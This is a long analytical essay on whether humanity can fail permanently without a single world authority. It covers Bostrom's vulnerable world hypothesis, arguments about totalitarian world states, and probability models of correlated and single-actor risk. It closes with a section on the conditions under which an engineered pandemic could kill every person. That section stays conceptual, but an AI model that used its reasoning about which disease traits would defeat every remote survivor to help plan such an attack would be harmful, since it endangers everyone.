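# How a World Without a Central Authority Can Fail Permanently

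## What makes a failure permanent, and what a world without a central authority is

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Researchers who study nuclear war, engineered disease and advanced artificial intelligence use the term for the worst outcomes these could cause, including but not limited to extinction. Some of them also ask whether a world of sovereign states can avoid such an event, or whether humanity needs a single authority that can overrule every state. Writers who distrust a single authority sometimes reply that a divided world can always recover from its disasters, because some part of it survives or stays free, and that only a world under one authority can fail permanently. The strong form of this permanence claim is that only centralized failures last, and the weak form is that they last more often than others.

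### Permanent loss

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as getting stuck with a bad set of futures, and he distinguishes three cases. After extinction, those futures contain no humans. After a collapse that is never reversed, they contain humans but no civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization continues in a terrible form, with little or no value, and its members cannot escape it. Lock-in is a broader term for a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, that has become so stable that nothing later is likely to change it. A lock-in could in principle be benign, but the kind at issue here destroys most of humanity's potential.

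A virus that killed every person on Earth would cause human extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives examples of the other two kinds of permanent failure, unrecovered collapse and lock-in. In its example of collapse, a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, and advanced technological civilization never returns. In its example of lock-in, an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people born afterwards live badly under it.

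Greaves also explains why extinction alone makes a poor definition. Something will eventually end the human species, at the latest the heat death of the universe, so only a premature end could be a catastrophe. It would also not be a catastrophe in itself if humans evolved into a different species, or left a ruined Earth for equally good lives on other planets. She revises the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, but rejects this as too narrow because it leaves out the collapse and the dictatorship. She adds that philosophers disagree about how bad an early extinction would be, and some doubt that it would be bad at all. This disagreement does not affect whether extinction is permanent, since it is irreversible however bad it is.

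Irreversibility is much harder to establish for a collapse. Under the definition in *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, a collapse must be both global and irreversible to qualify. This excludes a collapse on one continent. If a collapse is worldwide but the survivors' descendants rebuild after five hundred years, it counts only as a "global catastrophe", however many people died. Rebuilding does not have to restore present institutions and technologies. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask whether enough capacity for a viable human future remains or can return, whatever happens to them.

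The same two writers insist on a separate argument for each step, because evidence for one is not evidence for the next: the first failure, its spread, the breakdown of whatever should have stopped it, and the loss of any realistic way to recover. Claims of extinction need the most support, because people live in many places under different conditions and some may adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why adaptation would fail everywhere.

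Nobody can observe permanence at the time. Greaves imagines a worldwide totalitarian takeover, achieved with the help of AI, that seems highly likely to last. An observer writing soon afterwards would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but if there is some chance that the dictatorship will fall, there is the same chance that the observer is wrong. Similarly, people still living by subsistence farming three centuries after a collapse could not know what their descendants might build centuries later. Calling a collapse or a lock-in permanent is therefore a probabilistic forecast. Greaves also considers definitions based on expected value, under which an event can count as an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens, because of its effect on humanity's prospects.

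### Central authority and the divided world

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. "Central authority" is a plainer term for the same thing.

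A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship, but Bostrom also counts a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. He even counts a world without any ruling institution, if every advanced culture came to share the same basic values or if one self-enforcing moral code spread to everyone. A singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine that only enforced a few background rules might go almost unnoticed. All of these could solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and all of them end up worse off. An arms race is the standard example.

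A decentralized world has several independent powers, none of which can overrule all the others. Bostrom describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, but neither acquired anything like the supremacy in his definition. Without such supremacy, states can still bind themselves by treaty, and this can work up to a point. In a later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom gives international agreements part of the credit for the fact that only nine states had nuclear weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima, but he also observes that no one could make those states give the weapons up.

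The United States was the only nuclear power in 1945, but the world stayed divided, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. A leading power becomes a central authority when it can stop the others from catching up. Bostrom thinks that a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or in molecular nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at molecular scale, could put one agency in that position. A divided world can thus become centralized without a vote or a treaty.

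Bostrom already outlines much of the permanence claim. When a single state goes bad, he writes, its neighbors can limit the damage by outcompeting it, intervening in it, taking in its emigrants or offering its people a better example. A bad singleton would have no neighbors, and he thinks that with good enough surveillance it might be "perpetually stable".

### The semi-anarchic default condition

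His 2019 paper describes the opposite danger. Bostrom compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

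A world without a central authority, in Bostrom's sense, has three features. First, preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance is limited. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems, especially where states see vital security interests at stake. Third, people and governments have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

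A semi-anarchic world is not quite the same as a decentralized one. Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a government above the states. Bostrom's term also covers states' incomplete control over their own people. For example, he notes that even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. A world government with ordinary police would still have this second problem, while rival states that each watched their own citizens perfectly would still have no government above them.

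A black ball could do its damage in several ways. In Bostrom's thought experiment "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and the apocalyptic residual is large enough to supply a bomber for each of several hundred cities. In "safe first strike", only great powers have the weapon, but whichever strikes first survives, so fear alone can push two rivals toward a war that neither wants. In "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and billions of small, ordinary decisions add up to ruin without any malicious actor or great power being needed. The last type is pure bad luck, such as a high-energy physics experiment that, contrary to all calculations, starts a reaction that converts the whole planet into strange matter. Bostrom stipulates that in this type even perfectly coordinated actors would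 have gone ahead, believing that the benefits outweighed the risk, so such a disaster could strike a divided world without division having caused it.

His remedy for most of these is much stronger preventive policing together with much stronger global governance. In theory, a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency could provide the global governance. He presents this as one weighty consideration and declines to judge the overall balance. He also warns in the same paper that a world government would create a single point of failure. He regards the hypothesis itself as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

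### Devastation and recovery

Bostrom defines "civilizational devastation" as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in global GDP that lasts for more than a decade. These thresholds are very high by historical standards. Fifteen percent of the population is more than twice the share killed by the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War combined. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less and was mostly over within a few years.

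Bostrom's threshold is also deliberately set well below existential catastrophe. He mentions a separate version of the hypothesis, about extinction or the permanent blighting of humanity's future, but sets it aside. He wants to know whether the default condition is dangerous enough to justify surveillance and global government on a scale that most people would otherwise reject, and he reasons that a disaster far short of extinction is enough for that purpose. Under the economic criterion, a world that lost 60 percent of its output and regained it in the fifteenth year would meet the threshold, even though it had recovered.

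The Black Death is the nearest historical case in terms of deaths. Fabiano (2023), in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, estimates that it killed about 10 percent of the world's people. He adds a third of Europe (5.5 percent of the world's people), a similar rate in the Middle East and North Africa (1.5 percent) and, because Asian records hardly exist, an assumed rate half as high as Europe's for China alone (3 percent). An earlier review he cites gives a range of 5 to 15 percent. The historian Ian Morris (2017), in *Plagues and Socioeconomic Collapse*, accepts a higher toll, between a third and a half of the people in China, the Middle East and Europe. By Fabiano's population shares, that is roughly 13 to 20 percent of the world. The plague therefore came close to the 15 percent line and may have crossed it.

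The Black Death did not end civilization, though many contemporaries thought it would. According to a lecture summary from Darwin College in Cambridge, economists have argued over the past thirty years that the plague left Europe with more land per worker and that ordinary people's incomes had doubled by 1450. This is good evidence that a loss of that size can be temporary, but not that it always is. An epidemic leaves fields, tools and buildings intact, while a nuclear war would not, and the same lecture set out to explain why some plagues do lead to collapse. Genetic evidence points to a deeper loss in prehistory, a bottleneck that may have cut the breeding population outside Africa by 40 to 90 percent. Fabiano calls it the closest humanity ever came to extinction. But some researchers dispute it, and since it lasted for hundreds of generations, we can learn little from it about recovery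 from a sudden loss.

So the Vulnerable World Hypothesis could be true in a world that always recovers. This is easy to miss in loose summaries. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) quotes the exact definition, but opens by describing intelligent species that discover technologies with which they "wipe themselves out". It also proposes a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the extinguishing of civilization near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic state. Taken literally, the two hypotheses are compatible, because both would hold if some future technology were almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity and could never do worse.

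Bostrom comes close to describing a permanent failure at one point, in the darker version of "easy nukes". Order breaks down, and factions fight until nobody can assemble a bomb any longer. But the survivors remember how to make one, and the danger returns when their descendants relearn how to make sheet glass and electric current. He says a world becomes "permanently vulnerable" if no defense is possible and the technology is never lost. A world that stays exposed to disaster has not yet lost its future, though. To show that the failure is permanent, Bostrom would have to show that every later recovery also fails. He offers the cycle as part of a story and does not argue for that step.

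### Beginning, aftermath and reversal

Disputes about the permanence claim tend to treat three questions as one: whether the disaster begins in a divided world, whether the world is still divided afterwards, and whether anyone can reverse the result.

The Black Death began in a divided world and left it divided, and the losses proved reversible. Suppose instead that several states race for a decisive weapon, and the winner's rulers use it to govern everyone else permanently. This catastrophe begins in a divided world and ends in a centralized one, so it counts against decentralization if we classify failures by their origin and against central authority if we classify them by their outcome. The choice matters because classifying by outcome makes any takeover by a single ruler a centralized failure by definition, and the permanence claim then cannot be false for those cases.

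Other combinations are just as possible. A world dictatorship that broke up after forty years would be a centralized but temporary failure. A worldwide collapse would leave scattered groups with no power over one another, making the world more divided than it is now, and those groups might never recover. After extinction, the world would be neither united nor divided, because nobody would be left.

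Four outcomes could each begin in a world without a central authority, and each might be irreversible. An engineered pandemic could kill everyone. A nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities darkens and cools the planet, and the survivors' descendants might never rebuild industrial civilization. Humanity could lose control to many competing AI systems, none of which rules the others. Or one faction could defeat its rivals so completely that nobody could ever remove it.

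## The argument that only centralized failures are permanent

The case for the permanence claim begins by explaining why the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century fell or softened within a single lifetime. The economist Bryan Caplan offers an explanation in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to remake human nature, with an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the media, the army and the economy. He does not extend his explanation to ordinary authoritarian governments, which have often lasted a long time and remain common.

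### Why a totalitarian world state might last

Caplan argues that bad results did not bring these regimes down. Communist rule in the Soviet Union and China was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and Hitler, who faced no serious opposition at home, was removed only by military defeat.

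The weak point was succession. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, released most of the slave laborers and killed far fewer people. Deng Xiaoping, who took over after Mao, let peasants farm more or less privately and moved toward a market economy. In 1985 the Soviet leadership appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of hand, and the Soviet Union dissolved six years later. Caplan thinks the party could have avoided this by considering only hard-liners for the job.

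He then argues that new leaders so often moderate mainly because they can see other countries. People in the freer part of the world were plainly richer and happier, and senior officials knew this best because they traveled. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. That may protect a few generations of future leaders from foreign ideas, but a country that borrows nothing from abroad falls behind, and eventually its neighbors can remove its government at little risk. A totalitarian state with free neighbors must therefore either expose its future leaders to demoralizing comparisons or grow dangerously weak.

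Caplan concludes that a totalitarian world government "could permanently ignore the trade-off between stability and openness". Its officials would see no better society elsewhere, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. He thinks stagnation might even help it, because a rule against all change is easier to apply than a rule against dangerous changes. Of the writers discussed here, Caplan comes closest to stating the permanence claim.

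There is little historical evidence for this, as he admits. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in such quick succession that he counts their collapse as roughly one data point. It is also hard to tell how much foreign examples mattered. Officials who had lived through Stalin's purges had good reason to want an end to terror whatever they knew about the West, and officials of a world state would have the same reason. If so, a world tyranny could soften from within.

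In *Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments*, a writer on the discussion forum LessWrong took a similar view after an admittedly informal look at the historical record. Dictatorships did not seem very stable, and severe turns for the worse seemed unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. But the writer doubts that the record applies to a world without "rivals or safety valves", and wonders whether the Eastern bloc would have collapsed if so many of its people had not left. Tokugawa Japan and other isolated societies might show how a state changes without outside pressure, though none closely resembles a modern world government.

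Caplan expects new technology to make succession easier to control. A regime might use brain scans to find secret skeptics in the party, or genetic tests to keep independent-minded people out of it. It might also extend its leader's life, so that it rarely needed a successor. He thinks better surveillance of ordinary citizens would matter much less, because after Stalin the Soviet state kept the whole country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. But these methods would work in a single country as well as in a world state, so they would also make tyranny more durable in a divided world. A national regime that could reliably exclude every skeptic would have much less to fear from its neighbors' example, and only a stronger rival could remove it.

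### Nowhere to emigrate, and decay from within

Ilya Somin, a law professor, repeats Caplan's argument and adds one about emigration. In a 2024 essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, he describes moving to another country as "voting with your feet". He argues that one ballot almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to learn much about policy. People who emigrate get the government they choose, so they have a strong incentive to choose carefully. If a world government turned oppressive or corrupt, there would be "nowhere else to go", and everyone would have to live with it, "perhaps for a long time to come".

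Somin also describes two ways that rival societies have endangered totalitarian ones. They overthrew Nazi Germany by force, and their example helped bring about the reforms that ended communism in the Soviet bloc. He argues that a totalitarian world state would face neither danger and therefore "could easily last longer and be more oppressive than any we have seen before". Here he is comparing such a state with past regimes. Elsewhere he writes of a tyranny from which there "may be no escape", but in neither passage does he claim that escape would be impossible.

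Neither writer expects a world government to start out as a tyranny. Somin argues that small yearly risks add up, and imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year. He puts the chance that it becomes one within a century at 37 percent, but that is the chance that democracy survives (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The chance that it falls is about 63 percent, so Somin understates his own case.

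The same arithmetic applies to the dictatorship. If it too had a 1 percent chance of ending in any year, it would probably be gone within a century, and its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. It would need a yearly risk below about 1 in 1,400 to have an even chance of lasting that long. Removing foreign rivals would lower the risk, but a permanent regime would also have to survive succession struggles, coups, secession and its own mistakes.

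Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worries about decay as well as oppression. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he says a world government might rot, commit "civilizational suicide", or prevent space colonization. *Will World Government Rot?* presents rot as a neglected drawback of global governance. Some systems innovate and grow over time while others decay and die, and he suggests that more global governance might push the whole world system toward decay.

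Hanson argues in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that weak governments in the past left much to competition between societies, which drove useful cultural change. Strong governance allows a society to function with less competition, so its culture can drift into dysfunction with nothing to correct it. If many societies govern themselves strongly, some will pursue good goals and others bad ones, and he expects this variety to be beneficial in the long run, after a transition that might be painful. A single world society would have no such variety between societies.

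Hanson thinks a world government created soon, using present forms of government, "probably wouldn't last long", because governments seem to become less competent and less accountable as they grow, and many people would reject its authority. He worries about a competent one. Hanson invented futarchy, a system in which people agree on measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. He thinks a world government run this way, with the goal of preserving itself while keeping its residents content, might block every rival while humanity shrank "comfortably toward extinction". But he also thinks a large regional futarchy with a better long-term goal might get humanity to the stars. So the outcome depends on how well the authority governs, what it aims at, and how much of the world it rules.

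### The strong form and the weak form

None of these writers asserts the strong form of the permanence claim, that only a centralized world can fail permanently. Caplan describes a decentralized exception, the world of George Orwell's novel *1984*, which is divided among three totalitarian superstates that fight one another forever. Caplan thinks totalitarianism would be more stable in such a world than it was in the twentieth century, because officials would see only poverty and misery abroad and each state would have to keep pace only with other stagnant states. He also cites Orwell's view that a permanent enemy keeps ideological fervor alive, so that the three states "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn".

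Caplan does think a single world state would be safer for its rulers. With three states, one might fall so far behind that another conquered it, a step toward unification. A secession could also create a new country, which might liberalize and make the others look bad. A world state has one disadvantage that he does not discuss. When he summarized the chapter on the economics website Econlib (2005), a reader named Herb Kahler pointed out that a world government has no foreign enemy, and that would-be despots use such enemies to justify extraordinary powers. This is the converse of Orwell's point, and it gives some reason to think that a few mutually hostile tyrannies might be as durable as one.

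The other writers allow for exceptions too. Somin accepts that a world government might be the only solution to some grave danger. Caplan says that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. According to the LessWrong post, a single world government would reduce most of the large existential risks, with stable tyranny the one important exception. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, says that a regime could become dominant by conquest or by capturing a great power, as well as by taking over a world government, but that the path involves several unlikely steps.

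Caplan and Somin do support a version of the weak form that applies to tyrannies. A tyranny without outside rivals will probably last longer than one with them. The strong form requires extending this claim to every kind of failure, but the reasons for it do not carry over. The Soviet Union could change course because its people and institutions still existed and its leaders could see something better abroad. After extinction, nobody would be left to change course, and there would be no other society to learn from.

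Bostrom also objected, as Caplan reports in a footnote, that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one than the present system does. Caplan replies that major steps toward world government will happen democratically or not at all. The danger is then that a democratic world government later decays, with no outside world to correct it. Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could lead to world government by a non-democratic route. Caplan finds this highly implausible because modern communications would make it hard for any country to keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough. His case against world government therefore depends partly on a technical forecast about how quickly rivals can catch up.

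### Three ways back

Three things allow a divided world to recover: survivors elsewhere, rivals who can overthrow or outcompete a bad regime, and examples to copy. Emigration is a limited form of the first, since people who leave can carry on elsewhere.

A failed society can recover without force by following another's example. Somin believes that democracy's arrival in Spain and Portugal helped inspire its spread in Latin America in the 1980s. An example helps only if the failed society still has leaders or citizens able to change it. If its rulers refuse to change, rivals can step in, but only if they are strong enough, and in the nuclear age overthrowing a government by force may be too dangerous. Once a society has disappeared altogether, recovery depends on survivors who can live, reproduce and eventually rebuild without help.

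All three require at least one society to escape the failure, so for any given disaster, the permanence claim depends partly on how likely all societies are to fail together.

### When separate societies fail together

Suppose the world consists of *n* societies, and that in some period each of them fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that they all fail is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

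*p*^*n*

If ten societies each have a 50 percent chance of failing, independently of one another, the chance that all ten fail is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. A world state with the same fragility has a 50 percent chance of total failure. The best argument for division is that ten unreliable societies can together be very reliable, as long as their failures are independent.

Now suppose there is also an event that would destroy every society at once, and that it has probability *c*. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A hospital with ten backup generators in the same basement can lose all of them to one flood. With probability *c* the event happens and every society fails. With probability 1 − *c* it does not happen, and then total failure requires all the separate failures to coincide. The overall probability is

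*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*^*n*

If *c* is 5 percent, the chance that all ten societies fail rises about fiftyfold, from 0.1 to 5.1 percent, while each society's own risk rises only from 50 to 52.5 percent.

| Number of societies | All fail, independent failures only | All fail, with a 5 percent common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 28.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 50 | practically 0% | 5.0% |

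Adding more societies cannot bring the risk below *c*. A world of fifty countries is hardly safer than a world of ten if one pathogen or one global loss of sunlight would destroy them all.

That conclusion holds only if the common cause is certain to destroy every society it reaches. Suppose each society has a 10 percent chance of surviving, independently of the others. The probability that all of them fail is then about 35 percent for ten societies and about 0.5 percent for fifty. A defender of division can therefore accept that worldwide disasters may happen, as long as many communities would each have a real and separate chance of surviving.

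Policy partly determines the size of *c*, and countries can reduce it without a central authority. The loss of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, would have harmed every country. Somin credits the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a voluntary treaty, with great progress in curbing the pollution that depletes it. He argues that a few major powers can often deal with a global problem in this way, because each knows that the agreement would collapse without its participation. He also cites greenhouse gases, most of which come from the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China. However, the major powers may still fail to cooperate, and his reasoning applies only where a few governments control most of the danger.

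### When one actor is enough

Some disasters need only one person or group to start them. Suppose that *n* actors could each cause a worldwide catastrophe, and that each has a probability *q* of doing so in a given year, on purpose or by accident. A particular actor refrains with probability 1 − *q*. All of them refrain with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The probability that at least one does not is therefore

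1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 1,000 actors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk is about 9.5 percent a year and 63 percent over ten years. None of these actors is especially reckless. With 100 actors, the risk falls to about 1 percent a year and 9.5 percent over ten years.

The two formulas show how division can both protect and endanger humanity. When a disaster stays where it starts, humanity loses everything only if many societies fail at once, which is less likely when there are more of them. When a disaster spreads everywhere from wherever it starts, humanity is safe only if every actor capable of starting it refrains, so more such actors mean more risk. Dependence between actors also has opposite effects in the two cases. Societies that tend to fail at the same time are worse at insuring one another. But if the dangerous actors tend to be dangerous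 in the same years, because of the same war for instance, the chance that at least one is dangerous in a given year is lower.

A central authority would not necessarily solve the problem. If the actors are individuals, it would have to police them closely enough to lower either *n* or *q*. It could also cause the catastrophe itself. In the example above, a single ruler with exclusive control of the technology would be more dangerous than the 1,000 independent actors if his chance of causing the catastrophe were above 9.5 percent a year.

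That is a high figure, but the ruler's chance would not necessarily be close to zero. Somin points out that fear of retaliation has restrained nuclear states since 1945, and that a world tyranny with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could use them against a rebellious city. Caplan adds that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, which helps explain why Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

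### Are such technologies likely?

The second formula matters only if many actors can cause a worldwide disaster. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018) doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. People warn of this trend in guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but he had not yet seen a data series that shows it for any of them.

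Hanson later added two remarks that support his view. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. In 2018, Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, plotted an index of the theoretical killing power of weapons through history. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons had about equal killing power per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. One of Hanson's readers objected that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. That is a fair criticism of killing power per dollar as a measure, though a thief would still need the skills to use the weapon.

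If only the nine nuclear states can cause a worldwide disaster, *n* is nine. If each has the same 1 in 10,000 yearly chance as before, the total risk is about 0.09 percent a year instead of 9.5 percent. But these observations are about existing weapons, while Bostrom's hypothesis is about future inventions. A flat trend is some reason to expect the trend to continue, but it cannot rule out an invention that breaks the pattern, and the damage might be done before that invention showed up in the data.

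Hanson also objects to planning around extreme cases. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh unlikely catastrophes that call for more government against unlikely ones that call for less. Caplan makes a sharper version of this objection, which he repeated on Econlib (2008) when the book came out. He argues that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes could be preparing the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. This is a strong objection to building a world state on a guess, but a weaker defense of the claim that only centralized failures are permanent, because even an unlikely invention would be enough to show that a divided world can fail permanently.

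The index of killing power is also a poor guide to infectious weapons. A rifle or a bomb kills the people it is aimed at, and killing more people takes more rifles or a bigger bomb. An infectious disease copies itself, so the number of deaths depends much less on its maker's budget than on how it spreads and how well people can defend themselves.

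## Engineered pandemics that could kill everyone

An engineered pandemic is a worldwide outbreak of a disease that people have altered or built, released by accident or in a deliberate attack. It is the simplest counterexample to the permanence claim. A single laboratory or armed group could start one in a world of nearly two hundred states, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to reverse the result. It is harder to show that a pandemic could kill everyone, because a disease that kills most people is much easier to imagine than one that kills all of them.

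### How far an epidemic spreads

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune yet. An epidemic grows if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. As the disease spreads, it runs short of people who can still catch it, so it usually ends before it has reached everyone. The final-size equation gives the share of the population, *z*, that has caught the disease by the end:

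*z* = 1 − exp(−R0 *z*)

Here exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The equation comes from the chance that one person escapes infection. In a population of *N* people who all mix equally, each infected person passes the disease to R0 others, so the chance of catching it from any one of them is about R0/*N*. By the end, *zN* people have had the disease. The chance of escaping all of them is (1 − R0/*N*)^(*zN*), which for a large population is very close to exp(−R0 *z*). The share of people who escape is also 1 − *z*, so 1 − *z* = exp(−R0 *z*). Because *z* appears on both sides, one finds it by guessing a value and correcting it until the two sides agree.

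For a disease with an R0 of 3, *z* is about 0.94, so 7.7 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people would catch it. If 99 percent of them died, about 565 million people would still be alive, roughly the world's population in 1600. About 488 million of these would never have caught the disease, and 77 million would have recovered.

| R0 | Share of people who catch it | Survivors if 99% of the infected die | Survivors if 99.99% of the infected die |
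|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.73 billion | 1.67 billion |
| 3 | 94% | 565 million | 489 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 139 million | 58 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 82 million | 1.2 million |
| 15 | practically 100% | 82 million | 0.8 million |

Measles is one of the most contagious human diseases, with an R0 that epidemiologists usually estimate at between 12 and 18. At that level, the equation implies that almost everyone is infected, so the number of survivors depends only on lethality. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, likewise calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive.

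The equation is only a rough guide. It assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and that nobody changes their behavior. In practice, frightened people stay at home and governments close borders. Both assumptions probably make the equation overstate how many people one wave would reach. It also assumes that recovery brings lasting immunity and that the disease never returns from animals or the environment. If either assumption failed, a later wave could reach people who had escaped the first. The equation also leaves out deaths from hunger, cold or other diseases once farms and hospitals have lost most of their workers.

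### What extinction would further require

To cause human extinction, a disease would need to kill practically everyone it infected. Rabies nearly always kills people once symptoms appear, but it hardly ever passes from one person to another. Among billions of people, some usually have unusual resistance to a disease, like the few who control HIV for decades without treatment. Natural selection may also favor milder strains, since a strain that kills its hosts quickly often has less time to spread. An engineered pathogen could start without the trade-offs of a natural one, but it would be subject to the same selection once it began to spread.

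An engineered pandemic would also have to reach people who have little contact with anyone else. Some are isolated already, such as the crews of Antarctic stations in winter and a few peoples who refuse contact with outsiders. Many more would cut themselves off once they understood the danger. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, similarly says that a catastrophe would have to remove virtually all people across the wide range of environments they inhabit and leave the rest unable to support themselves or reproduce.

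Finally, the disease would have to outlast that isolation. An ordinary epidemic eventually ends, and a community with enough food can wait until then. To reach the survivors, the disease would have to persist in animals, soil or water until they came out, or somebody would have to keep bringing it back to them. Vermeer thinks that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. That figure depends on the minimum viable population, the smallest group that can be expected to reproduce itself over the long run.

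The earlier formula for disasters that need only one actor assumes that they spread everywhere unaided, so this last requirement limits where it applies. If killing everyone took repeated attacks on remote communities, the attackers would need to stay alive, supplied and organized while the rest of the world died around them. Few terrorist groups or laboratories could do that. A lone actor could cause extinction only with a disease that needed no further help after a single release.

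### Whether a disease can end a species

Ecologists have studied the same problem in animals. In *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction* (2005), Francisco de Castro and Benjamin Bolker start from the simplest models, in which a parasite lives on one host species and spreads faster where hosts are more crowded. In these models the parasite always dies out before its host. For example, if R0 is 3 at the original density, each infected animal infects fewer than one other once two-thirds of the hosts have died, so the epidemic fades while a third of the population is still alive.

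De Castro and Bolker then review the exceptions to this result. Field studies most often point to a small host population before the epidemic or a reservoir, meaning another species or place where the parasite could persist. A small population can disappear by chance even if the disease would have spared a few individuals in a larger one. With a reservoir, the disease can keep infecting the last members of a dying species because it doesn't depend on them to persist.

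An epidemic can also drive its host extinct if each animal keeps meeting the same number of others even as the population shrinks (Boldin and Kisdi, 2016). This is called frequency-dependent transmission, and the facial tumor disease of the Tasmanian devil, an Australian marsupial, is a likely example. Devils spread the cancer by biting, and they seek each other out to mate and fight even when they are scarce.

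Human contact falls somewhere between these models. As the population shrank, people within a household or town would still meet about as many others as before, but contact between distant communities could drop almost to zero, particularly once planes and ships stopped running. A disease could therefore wipe out town after town and still fail to reach a remote island.

The best-documented case of disease driving mammals extinct comes from Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean. Black rats arrived there by ship in 1899, and within about ten years both native rat species were gone. In *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008) found genetic traces of a trypanosome in museum specimens of native rats caught after the black rats arrived, and none in earlier specimens. Trypanosomes are single-celled blood parasites, and this one is common in black rats.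 People on the island also reported seeing many sick native rats in the early 1900s.

The evidence is strong but circumstantial, because the rat is extinct and nobody can test whether the parasite would have killed it. The review *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* explains that researchers could draw an inference only because museums happened to hold specimens from before and after the parasite arrived. Almost no other historic extinction has such specimens, so disease may have played a part more often than anyone can show. But according to *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, a review of the mammal evidence, the rat study is the only one that meets reasonable criteria for naming disease as the main cause of a mammal species' extinction.

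The rats had both of the weaknesses that de Castro and Bolker describe. They lived on a single small island, surrounded by the black rats that carried the parasite. In the earlier calculation, they would count as one society rather than ten.

Amphibians are a more worrying precedent because the losses extend across continents. Most recorded extinctions from disease are of amphibians, and the main killer is the chytrid fungus, which attacks their skin. McCallum (2012), in *Disease and the dynamics of extinction*, discusses the fungus and the devils' tumor as two current threats in Australia, and identifies reservoir species and frequency-dependent transmission as the conditions under which an invading disease can, in theory, drive a species extinct. The fungus infects many kinds of frog, and those that tolerate it can keep passing it to vulnerable species. Many of the worst-affected frogs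 also live only in a few streams or on a single mountain range.

The animal record shows that disease can drive a species extinct but rarely does so when the species is numerous and widespread. Humans are both, and unlike frogs they can learn how a disease spreads and avoid it. The record is a weaker guide to diseases that nature has never produced, because a pathogen that needed no human host to persist would change the models' forecast. It could keep infecting people after most of them had died.

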